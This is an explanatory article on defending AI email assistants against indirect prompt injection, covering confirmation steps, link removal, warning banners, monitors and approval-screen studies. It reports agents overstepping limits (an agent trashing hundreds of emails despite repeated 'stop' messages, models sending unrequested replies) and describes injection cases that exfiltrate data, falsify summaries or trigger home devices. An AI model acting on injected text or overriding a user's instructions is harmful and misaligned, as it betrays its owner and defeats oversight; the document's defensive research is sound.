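# Confirmation steps, link removal and warning banners in AI assistants that can send email or delete data

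## How a message can turn an assistant against its owner

An AI email assistant is a language model with access to a person's mail, and often to their calendar and files. It can answer questions about them, and it can also reply to, forward, file and delete messages. Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Anyone who knows the owner's address can put text in front of the model. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in an email, file or web page, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. Three measures that users can see are meant to limit the damage. A confirmation step holds a proposed action until the user approves it. Link removal deletes or disables web addresses and images in the assistant's output. A warning banner alerts the user that some content is suspicious or that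 the product has blocked an attack.

These assistants are now ordinary consumer products. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, can search a Gmail account and draft, send, reply to and forward mail from it. Outside a setting called Auto mode, users must by default approve each email before Claude sends it, including replies and forwards, but they can turn this requirement off. Claude can archive mail or move it to the trash but cannot delete it permanently, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*.

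### Tool calls

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of functions, each with a description and the details it needs. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists functions with names like search_threads, get_message, forward and send_message. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for developers, sets out what happens next:

1. The application sends the user's request to the model together with the list of functions.
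2. The model returns either a plain answer or a structured request: the name of a function, with its details filled in.
3. The application runs the function. The model never does this itself.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, which writes its answer or requests another function.

Such a request, for example "forward this message to this address", is called a *tool call*. The model proposes the call and the application executes it, so a confirmation step fits between steps 2 and 3. The attacker gets in at step 4, when the result is added to everything the model has read so far. If the call was "fetch this email", that result is text somebody else wrote.

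### Why an email can pass for an order

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database doesn't run the contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the tokens before it. The user's request and a stranger's email arrive in the same sequence, and nothing in the mechanism separates commands from other text. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

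Developers label which parts of the sequence came from the user and which came from a tool, but the wording affects the model more than the labels do, so a line in an email that sounds like the owner can acquire some of the owner's authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity how it represents the source of a passage. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then tested them on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability that the model represented them as its own reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the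 whole conversation was labelled as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion about the source was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Better labels would help, but in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) think that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for an assistant that handles real correspondence. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the assistant should grant the request depends on whether the approval is real, which it often has no way to check. If it disregards such claims, it will delay legitimate refunds, but if it accepts them, an attacker only has to make one up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer this as an informal argument that no fixed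 rule can stop every such attack without blocking some honest mail.

### One inbox, three outcomes

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize nine unread emails. Eight are harmless, and the ninth looks like a supplier's note about an invoice. Below the visible text, its sender has added instructions to the assistant that the mail program shows as blank space. When the assistant fetches the emails, it receives those instructions as readable text.

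A message containing a prompt injection may well have no effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes between a message that contains an injection and a successful attack, in which the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's task. People do send such messages, though. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant. A successful attack may have any of three outcomes for the user.

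The assistant may issue a tool call that forwards a signed contract to an unfamiliar address or deletes Thursday's appointments, and the application carries it out. The user, who asked for a summary, may not learn of it for days. Even a weak cue can lead a model to overstep in this way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, a tool for sending email and user requests that called only for reading and summarizing. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, the model sent a reply in 54.0% of cases. When the email merely mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine, it still sent one in 49.8%. A version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. Most of this behavior is *overreach*, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it.

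The assistant may also produce a summary with a link or image whose web address contains private data, such as the subject lines of other messages. Whoever runs the site receives that data when the user clicks the link or the mail program loads the image. Security researchers call moving private data to someone who should not have it *exfiltration*.

A message can also make the assistant give its owner a false summary. Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, tested this with a summarizer built for the purpose (Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). The clean and doctored emails looked almost the same to a human reader, but 472 of the 1,009 characters that reached the model from the doctored one were hidden. In all ten runs on the doctored email, the summary gave a wrong date and an invoice amount of 46,200 euros, more than five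 times the real one. None of the summaries gave any sign of a contradiction. The runs show that this can happen without the reader being able to see it, but not how often it happens in real products, because Gibney used one message and one model, set the randomness to its minimum, and left out every recommended safeguard.

Real products have failed like this too. In *Phishing For Gemini*, Figueroa (2025) described a Gmail summary by Google's assistant Gemini that ended with a fake security alert, apparently from Google, with a phone number for the user to call. The email being summarized contained no link or attachment. The security company Permiso described the same trick in Microsoft's Copilot and argued convincingly that it works because people have been taught to distrust emails but not the summary panel.

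### The threat assessment of Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the most detailed study of what such messages can do to a commercial assistant. The researchers attacked their own accounts on three Gemini assistants (the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant) through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. In a typical trial, the user asked about upcoming events and Gemini read an invitation with instructions in its title. Gemini then took the harmful action when the user typed something like "thanks".

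Some attacks only changed what Gemini said during one conversation, while others wrote to the memory it keeps between conversations. Some misused the calendar's tools, such as an invitation that made Gemini delete a random event. The more alarming attacks crossed from one service to another, so that text in a calendar entry made Gemini open the windows of a flat, switch on a boiler, or start a Zoom call that filmed the user. In one trial, Gemini opened a web address in the phone's browser that contained the titles of six meetings, which sent them to an outside server.

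Nassi and colleagues rated fourteen outcomes and describe trials for eleven. Of the other three, they take the disinformation case from another researcher's earlier blog post, and infer phishing and the self-spreading "worm" from the results of their spam and email trials. Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most attacks average 2.5, or "very likely", because they need only a laptop, a computer science graduate, the victim's email address, less than a day of preparation and a routine question from the user.

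| Outcome | Rating without defences | Estimated rating with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, exfiltrating emails, worm | Critical | Medium |
| Exfiltrating meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

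Ten of the fourteen outcomes, or 71%, are rated high or worse. (The paper gives 73%, which fits if filming the user is counted twice, once for each of the two routes used.) The paper rates deleting events only medium, on the assumption that the user can easily restore them.

The right-hand column shows how much Nassi and colleagues estimate their own proposed defences would reduce the risk, not the effect of Google's fixes. They did not repeat their attacks against these defences, which include user confirmation but neither link removal nor warning banners. Impact stays the same, so the whole improvement comes from lower likelihood. They assume that an attacker would now need doctoral-level expertise, a cluster of specialized processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. This lowers the average score of the six likelihood factors to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely"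 ends. If they had scored any one factor one point higher, the attacks would count as "moderately likely", and all six outcomes now rated medium would be high.

Google's account is in an appendix to the paper. After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google broadened user confirmations, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. Google says that it reran the original attacks, with many variations, and that the defences held, but it gives no figures. Google also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's own product.

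### Google's five layers

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, lists the defences in order:

1. Content classifiers, which are separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out before Gemini answers.
2. "Security thought reinforcement": extra text around the content that reminds Gemini to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the material.
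3. Link removal. Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, and it checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for spotting dangerous sites. A bad link in a summary gives way to the words "suspicious link removed".
4. A confirmation step for certain actions. In Google's example a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it has found and waits for a yes.
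5. Notices to the user. When a defence has blocked something, a yellow banner appears with a link to a help page.

The classifiers and the model's training on examples of attacks are the first defenses, and they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other measures. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that this training lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5, but that no model is completely immune.

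By April 2026 Google had regrouped the layers. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation and link removal among the "deterministic" defences, which follow set policies that Google can change faster than it can retrain a model. In the unread-mail example, a rule that every forwarded message needs approval applies whether or not any software has detected the hidden text, so the contract is not sent until the user has reviewed the request. Link removal similarly protects the private data that the summary includes in a web address, as long as the filter recognizes the address as malicious.

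Neither confirmation steps nor link removal stops the false invoice amount, because a summary needs no approval and this one contains no link. The warning banner appears only if an earlier layer has detected the injection. In that case, according to Google's help pages, Gemini warns the user and either leaves the malicious message out of its answer or gives no answer. Otherwise, the user reads a summary of nine messages with the wrong invoice amount and no warning.

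## When the assistant has to stop and ask

Because a confirmation step comes before the application runs a tool call, a refusal leaves everything as it was. Products differ in the details, but a well-built confirmation step works roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call, and the application holds it back.
2. Ordinary program code reads the exact details, such as the function, the message and the recipient's address. It takes them from the call itself, because the model's description of the call may be wrong.
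3. A rule determines whether to allow the call, ask the user or refuse.
4. If the rule requires a question, the application pauses the agent and shows the user the proposed call.
5. If the user approves, the application runs the call with exactly those details. A changed recipient or attachment needs a new approval, and an unused approval expires.
6. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the application blocks the call.
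7. The application logs the call, the decision and the time.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give most of this procedure as a formal algorithm in *ClawGuard*. ClawGuard is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The researchers tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. ClawGuard's rules are lists of forbidden and permitted commands, files and network destinations. An item on both lists counts as forbidden. A single tool call can involve several items, and one forbidden item is enough to block it. If nothing is forbidden but some item is on neither list, the call goes into an approval queue, and the agent pauses until the user answers or a time limit runs out. ClawGuard also queues commands that look disguised, for instance by an encoding that would hide a forbidden word.

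In the unread-mail example, a rule permits reading mail, so the assistant fetches all nine messages without asking. Hidden instructions in the ninth then lead the model to request a call that forwards the signed contract. The application checks the function, the message and the address, and finds that forwarding requires approval. The user, who is waiting for a summary, is instead asked to approve forwarding the contract. If she refuses, or doesn't respond before the request expires, the contract isn't forwarded. In both cases, the log records the attempted forward and the address, which will help whoever investigates the ninth email.

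Suppose that she had earlier approved forwarding the same contract to her accountant. If the application recorded only that she had approved "forwarding", that approval would also let the attacker's call through. The application therefore has to store the approved details and compare them with the call it is about to run. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for developers from Amazon's cloud computing business, accepts standing approvals, which also cover later calls. But it advises developers to limit each one to a specific command or resource, make it revocable, and either exclude riskier operations or ask about them again at intervals. In AWS's view, approving every future call of a given type effectively ends human oversight of that type.

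If the assistant treats silence as refusal, a reply due at noon won't go out if the user is away, but the alternatives seem worse. An agent that waits forever gets stuck, and one that goes ahead after a delay gives an attacker a reason to pick a moment when nobody is looking. AWS recommends a time limit after which the application typically blocks the operation, though it can refer the question to a second person first.

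The approval also has to come from the user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, handles files and runs code for a user. In a test version with its safeguards switched off, prompt injections could make the agent log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. With the default safeguards on, none of the 24 attack scenarios worked. Those safeguards included approvals, but they also isolated the agent from the user's files and saved logins, so the test doesn't show how much the approvals contributed.

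Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on existing collections of attacks, and had the software refuse every approval request automatically. Attacks that placed instructions in web pages and documents, which are the most similar to a malicious email, succeeded in at most 6.2% of cases without ClawGuard and at most 0.9% with it. Instructions in tool descriptions were harder to stop, succeeding in an average of 38% of cases across the five models without ClawGuard and 10.5% with it. Because every approval request was refused, most of the attacks that still succeeded probably used tool calls that the rules allowed without approval. A real user would approve some requests, which would let some attacks through but also allow some legitimate emails to be sent.

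### A request in the prompt and a rule in code

Telling the assistant to ask first does not give the same protection, because the software can drop that instruction during a long session. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her own account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session because the model is running out of room for text. The condensed version left out her instruction.

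A screenshot of the conversation shows the agent running commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then told it three times in the next three minutes to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own message in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

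Nobody had attacked Yue, so this was purely overreach by the agent. Her instruction was text in the same sequence as her emails, and no program checked the agent's calls against it. A rule in the application's code is outside the model's context, so compaction can't remove it, and the application applies it to every call. Such a rule would have stopped the first batch of deletions if it could detect them. OpenClaw was deleting mail through a general tool for running typed commands, so a rule for a "delete email" function would never have applied. The rule would have had to check the text of the command, as ClawGuard's rules do.

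OpenClaw apparently had one useful rule in code. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue about a plain "stop" command built into the software. Her messages were "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". If the command works only as a single word, all three went to the model as ordinary text. Exact matching makes a coded rule dependable, but it doesn't help someone in a hurry who doesn't know the exact word.

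Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The agent also wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to show the plan, get approval, and then act. Text in that file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware explains, so the agent should not lose the rule in the same way again. But the rule works only if the model follows it, and a malicious email can contain text that contradicts it.

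In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen can pause for a user's approval while they work, sixteen let someone limit in advance what the agent can reach, and fourteen accept written policies. Five of the fourteen policy mechanisms depend on the model's own compliance, including the instruction files that users write for the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor. The paper calls this "LLM self-compliance" and compares it to asking the agent to promise to behave. Developers and administrators write most of the rules that code enforces, so ordinary users tend to get self-compliance, the weakest kind of policy.

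The 21 systems are coding, computer-use and enterprise platforms, so the survey is only indirect evidence about email assistants. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and recorded whether each system offers approval at all. They didn't measure how often systems request it or how well users respond. They also take the popularity of human approval as evidence that it is more reliable than automated checks. That seems hasty, since companies may have chosen human approval because it is easy to build.

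### Choosing which calls need a question

An application that asked for confirmation of every tool call would interrupt the user nine times before it had read the unread mail. Frequent requests to approve harmless actions also cause approval fatigue, in which people give less attention to each request. Developers therefore need a rule for deciding which calls require confirmation. They can base it on the type of action, its consequences, a model's judgement, or whether the assistant has read untrusted content.

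The table applies simple versions of these rules to four calls the assistant might attempt after reading the nine emails. It leaves out the model's judgement, which can vary from one run to the next.

| Proposed call | By type of action | By whether the user can reverse it | By whether the assistant has read untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the contract to a stranger, as the attacker wants | Ask | Ask | Ask |
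| Move Thursday's appointments to the trash, as the attacker wants | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| Open a web address containing subject lines, as the attacker wants | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Archive a newsletter, as the user wants | Ask | Allow | Ask |

#### Type of action

With a fixed list of actions that need approval, the assistant can read freely but must ask before it sends, changes or deletes anything. Google's example, in which Gemini lists Saturday's events before deleting them, fits this pattern. The user wanted the deletion, so the question mainly guards against mistakes, such as choosing the wrong Saturday or deleting an event the user had forgotten. The same rule would also pause a deletion triggered by instructions that an attacker had planted in an invitation.

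According to Gavish, Google was running its deterministic defences from a central Policy Engine by April 2026. The engine stores settings for basic tool calls, link filtering and "tool chaining", the use of one tool after another. When someone discovers a new attack, engineers can add a narrow fix there, such as a text pattern that matches it. Gavish doesn't list the individual policies, so a user can't tell from his account exactly which tool calls make Gemini ask for confirmation.

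An action's type is a crude guide to its harm. Forwarding a recipe to a friend and forwarding a contract to a stranger are the same type, so a fixed list of types that require confirmation produces many needless questions. It can also miss harmful calls in a category that looks safe, such as opening web pages. The address of a page can carry data out, as it did with meeting titles in the trials by Nassi and colleagues. ClawGuard is less prone to missing such calls because it checks network destinations as well as commands.

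#### Consequences

Rules about consequences come closer to what users care about. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan's program uses a language model to label each tool's consequences based on its name, description and input format. Ordinary code then applies the strictest relevant rule to every call, and asks the user if a rule is missing or a label is uncertain.

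Yan tested the labelling on 100 tools that weren't used to develop it, from a collection that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model's full set of labels for a tool matched the human annotators' in 69% of cases, and its main label matched in 90%. Mistakes matter most when the model is confident, because the wrong rule then applies without anyone being asked. Even a correct label describes only what the tool does in general, and the labelling model isn't given the details of the individual call. A function that edits a shared document, for example, might fix a typo or reveal a password.

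Developers can also have the assistant ask only before actions that the user can't reverse. When a user asks the Gemini app to add a calendar event, the app shows a notification afterwards with an Undo button, although Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* warns that some things can't be undone. Undo works well for a user who is watching, but one who asked for a summary of her mail has no reason to check Thursday's calendar. If the assistant deletes appointments from it, she may notice only after she has missed them.

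The number of messages affected also matters. People can usually recover trashed and archived mail, but few would want an assistant to move hundreds of messages without asking. AWS suggests combining the type of operation with signals about the particular request, including how frequent such requests are. A limit on the number of deletions might have stopped Yue's agent early, even if the rules treated moving one message to the trash as harmless.

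#### A model's judgement

The effect of some actions depends on the situation. For example, clicking a button on a web page may open a menu or place an order. Magentic-UI handles this with an "action guard", for which its developers marked each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For a click, which is "maybe" irreversible, a separate language model examines the proposed action and determines whether the user needs to approve it. This model determines only whether approval is needed, whereas an automated reviewer can also allow or block a call itself.

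An assistant can ask too often or too rarely, and users disagree about which it is doing. Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more questions than were strictly needed. Four wanted approval for payments, and one mentioned sending emails. The study is too small to set a threshold for when to ask, but it suggests that no single threshold will suit everyone.

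Failing to ask does more damage than asking needlessly, and attackers can try to make the assistant skip the question. AWS warns that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request may wrongly classify the request as low-risk. It therefore recommends that ordinary code decide whether to ask, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the code checks again. Magentic-UI partly follows this advice, because its model doesn't decide whether to ask about actions that the developers marked as always irreversible.

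#### Untrusted content

The possible source of a request also matters. Before the assistant opens any mail, a request to forward a contract can only come from the user or a mistake by the model, but after it reads a stranger's email, the request may have come from the stranger. A program can track this by marking outside content as untrusted and passing the mark on to whatever the assistant produces from it, a technique security researchers call *taint tracking*. If a sensitive call depends on marked content, the application asks the user to confirm the call or refuses to make it.

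The method's great advantage is that nobody needs to recognize the attack. Its typical error is marking too much. A model reads everything as one sequence, so a single outside email may influence anything it writes afterwards, and the cautious solution is to mark the whole session. But an email assistant begins most tasks by reading outside mail, so the rule amounts to asking about every sensitive call, including sending a reply the user has just dictated.

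Wang and colleagues describe a finer method that tries to pass on the mark only when the outside content influences the output. It agreed with the stricter method in more than 85% of cases and marked considerably less. They found eight research papers on labelling data or tools by trust, but no deployed system that offers such labels to users. Their count leaves out labels that users can't see, such as those inside Salesforce's business platform, so some products may track untrusted content without showing users. Google's tool-chaining policies might do something similar, for example by restricting what an assistant can send after it has read a stranger's email, but Gavish doesn't explain how they work.

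ClawGuard partly avoids the problem by setting its rules before the agent has read anything from outside. The model uses only the user's request to list the files, websites and commands that the task needs, and the user confirms or edits the list. A fixed set of basic prohibitions overrides this list.

Zhao and colleagues describe a user who wants a summary of three blog posts. The rules let the agent access the blog's address and save the summary to a folder, but forbid it to run commands. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the resulting call because it breaks both the rule against running commands and a basic prohibition on reading stored keys. The agent then saves the summary without asking anything further.

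For the nine unread emails, the list would include reading mail but not forwarding it. This approach suits narrow tasks, but if the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox, nobody can list the necessary actions before reading the mail.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini ask about

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. ChatGPT may also deny some requests without asking the user.

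Users can adjust how often ChatGPT asks, with settings that range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", according to OpenAI. The low-risk setting applies unless another account, workspace or app setting overrides it. "Allow all actions" lets supported actions run without another confirmation. OpenAI warns that this option carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, but offers it for some apps and accounts. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes clicking "Details" to check the exact message and then "Allow" to send it.

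Gemini gained a similar step when Google let it send emails and schedule meetings from across its Workspace apps. According to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (September 2026), Gemini first shows a preview card that the user can review, edit and confirm. An edit changes what Gemini will do, so the approval has to apply to the edited version. The announcement covers messages to other people and calendar commitments but doesn't mention deletion. In 2025 Google wrote only that deleting a calendar event "may trigger" a request for confirmation.

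Both companies sensibly leave room for context, but their descriptions don't let a user predict whether the assistant will ask before a particular deletion. The rules for sending email are clearer. Gemini shows its preview card, Claude asks by default before each email, and OpenAI lists sending an email first among the actions that may need review. In the unread-mail example, a user with ChatGPT's low-risk setting should therefore be asked before the contract is sent. A user who had chosen "Allow all actions" for the mail app might not be asked, and unless another defence blocked the model's call, the contract would go to the stranger immediately.

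## What the confirmation screen tells the user

When an application asks for confirmation before forwarding the contract, the user can judge only what the screen shows her. She would probably refuse if it showed an unfamiliar address, but probably not if it only asked whether to finish processing her inbox, even though the tool call would be the same. Wang and colleagues list the amount of information shown at the moment of decision as one of six choices in designing an approval step. Others include when to ask and which answers to offer. A careful user can make up for some bad design choices, but she can't make up for missing information.

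At minimum, the screen should show the exact content of the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to outside services, recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before each call, to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration. An earlier version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) gives the same advice. This is still only a recommendation, and some products skip confirmation altogether. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking, and a browser log marked the call as needing no approval. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove Claude's access to the tool. A draft does little harm because nobody else receives it, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would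 expect to be asked.

### The invoice file

Even a screen with every detail of the call can mislead. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The task then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains injected instructions.
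2. Following them, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Everything on the screen is true, but if the user approves, the auditor receives the data the user wanted to hold back.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger, is visible in the call itself, and the stranger's address may be enough for the reviewer to spot it.

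Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents, mostly coding assistants. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some look mainly at one detail, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. This makes the invoice example more worrying, because the named file is the detail that looks harmless.

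### Four screens and 960 decisions

To find out what a confirmation screen needs to show, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused twelve actions proposed by an agent, six of them legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to twelve steps.

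The *short description* screen briefly described the next action, as many products do. *Exact details* added the tool's actual inputs. *Full log* also gave the user's original instructions and every earlier event in chronological order. *Combined consequence* contained the same facts as the full log, but it quoted the original instructions at the top, highlighted the relevant events, and connected them in a short statement just above the buttons. For the invoice file, the statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. It didn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction "summary totals only".

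| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

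Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points when the screen arranged the same facts around the consequence. After adjusting for the type and length of task, the order of the questions, and variation between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate this second difference at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The researchers call the results exploratory and did not preregister their analyses, that is, publicly commit to them in advance. The paper doesn't say whether they assigned people to screens at random.

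People who saw the combined-consequence screen stopped 37 more unsafe actions than people who saw the short description, but they took twice as long and refused seven more of the 120 legitimate actions. Half of all the actions in the study were unsafe, and the trade-off would be worse where unsafe requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, then for each additional unsafe action they stopped, users would refuse about 190 more legitimate ones and spend roughly 15 more hours deciding. Many of those refusals would mean only a second attempt, but it seems wise to save such detailed screens for actions that could do serious damage.

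Showing the combined consequence didn't help with every kind of violation. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with this screen and the same number with the full log, though 30 decisions per screen are too few to establish whether the screens differ. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed when data has passed through several files, and that a small diagram of the chain might work better.

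The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, advises organizations to keep approval requests short and clear instead of showing people long logs, while making the risk plain. These results only partly support that advice. The log was the slowest of the four screens, and participants rated it the most demanding, but it led to far fewer unsafe approvals than the short description. A short screen is an improvement only if a person or program has picked out the facts that matter.

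A clearer display can also make people too sure of themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with twelve people, on how users check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the action guard. One participant believed the agent's log when it recorded adding three items to a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser had gained only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

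Hossain and colleagues found the opposite. Confidence matched correctness slightly better on the combined-consequence screen than on the log, though this difference too could be chance. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people check finished answers instead of approving single actions. In another study of oversight, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. People can evidently work hard at checking and still miss the evidence they need, which is a good reason to put the decisive fact next to the buttons.

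### Tracing where a file came from

In the study of the four screens, the statements of consequences were correct because the researchers had prepared the scenarios. A real product would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this in four steps:

1. A recorder logs the calls that the agent actually makes, with their inputs and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them.
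2. A tracker keeps a list of each file's ancestors. A new file inherits the ancestors of everything that went into it.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor combines the proposed call with this history and compares the result with the user's instructions.
4. The monitor labels the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the history is incomplete.

This resembles taint tracking, except that the marks follow private data instead of a stranger's text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version in which every piece of data has a list of people who may read it. Anything made from two sources may be read only by people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a file made from the two. The agent can send data only to people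 on that data's list, unless the user approves an exception.

For the invoices, this rule would stop report.csv because the auditor isn't permitted to read the raw rows. But it would also stop the summary the user asked for, since the agent calculates the totals from those rows. Kolluri and colleagues let the user decide whether to approve such releases, arguing that whether it is acceptable to share private information depends heavily on the situation. Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead examines how the agent made the file, so it can distinguish adding up the rows from copying them.

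The researchers tested the monitor on 120 scripted moments when an agent was about to break the user's instructions and 120 similar but legitimate ones. It caught 107 of the violations, missed seven and labelled six unknown. On the legitimate actions it raised five false alerts and returned two unknowns. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the cumulative violations, which shows that checking actions one at a time misses most of them. Without the comparison with the user's own instructions it caught 30, and false alerts tripled to 15, so a generic warning that an action is sensitive is a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user asked for.

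The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, setting the monitor to block both violations and unknowns. Blocking reduced the number of malicious runs in which unauthorized actions went through from 52 to 6 of 120 for Llama, and from 58 to 7 of 120 for Qwen. With blocking on, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

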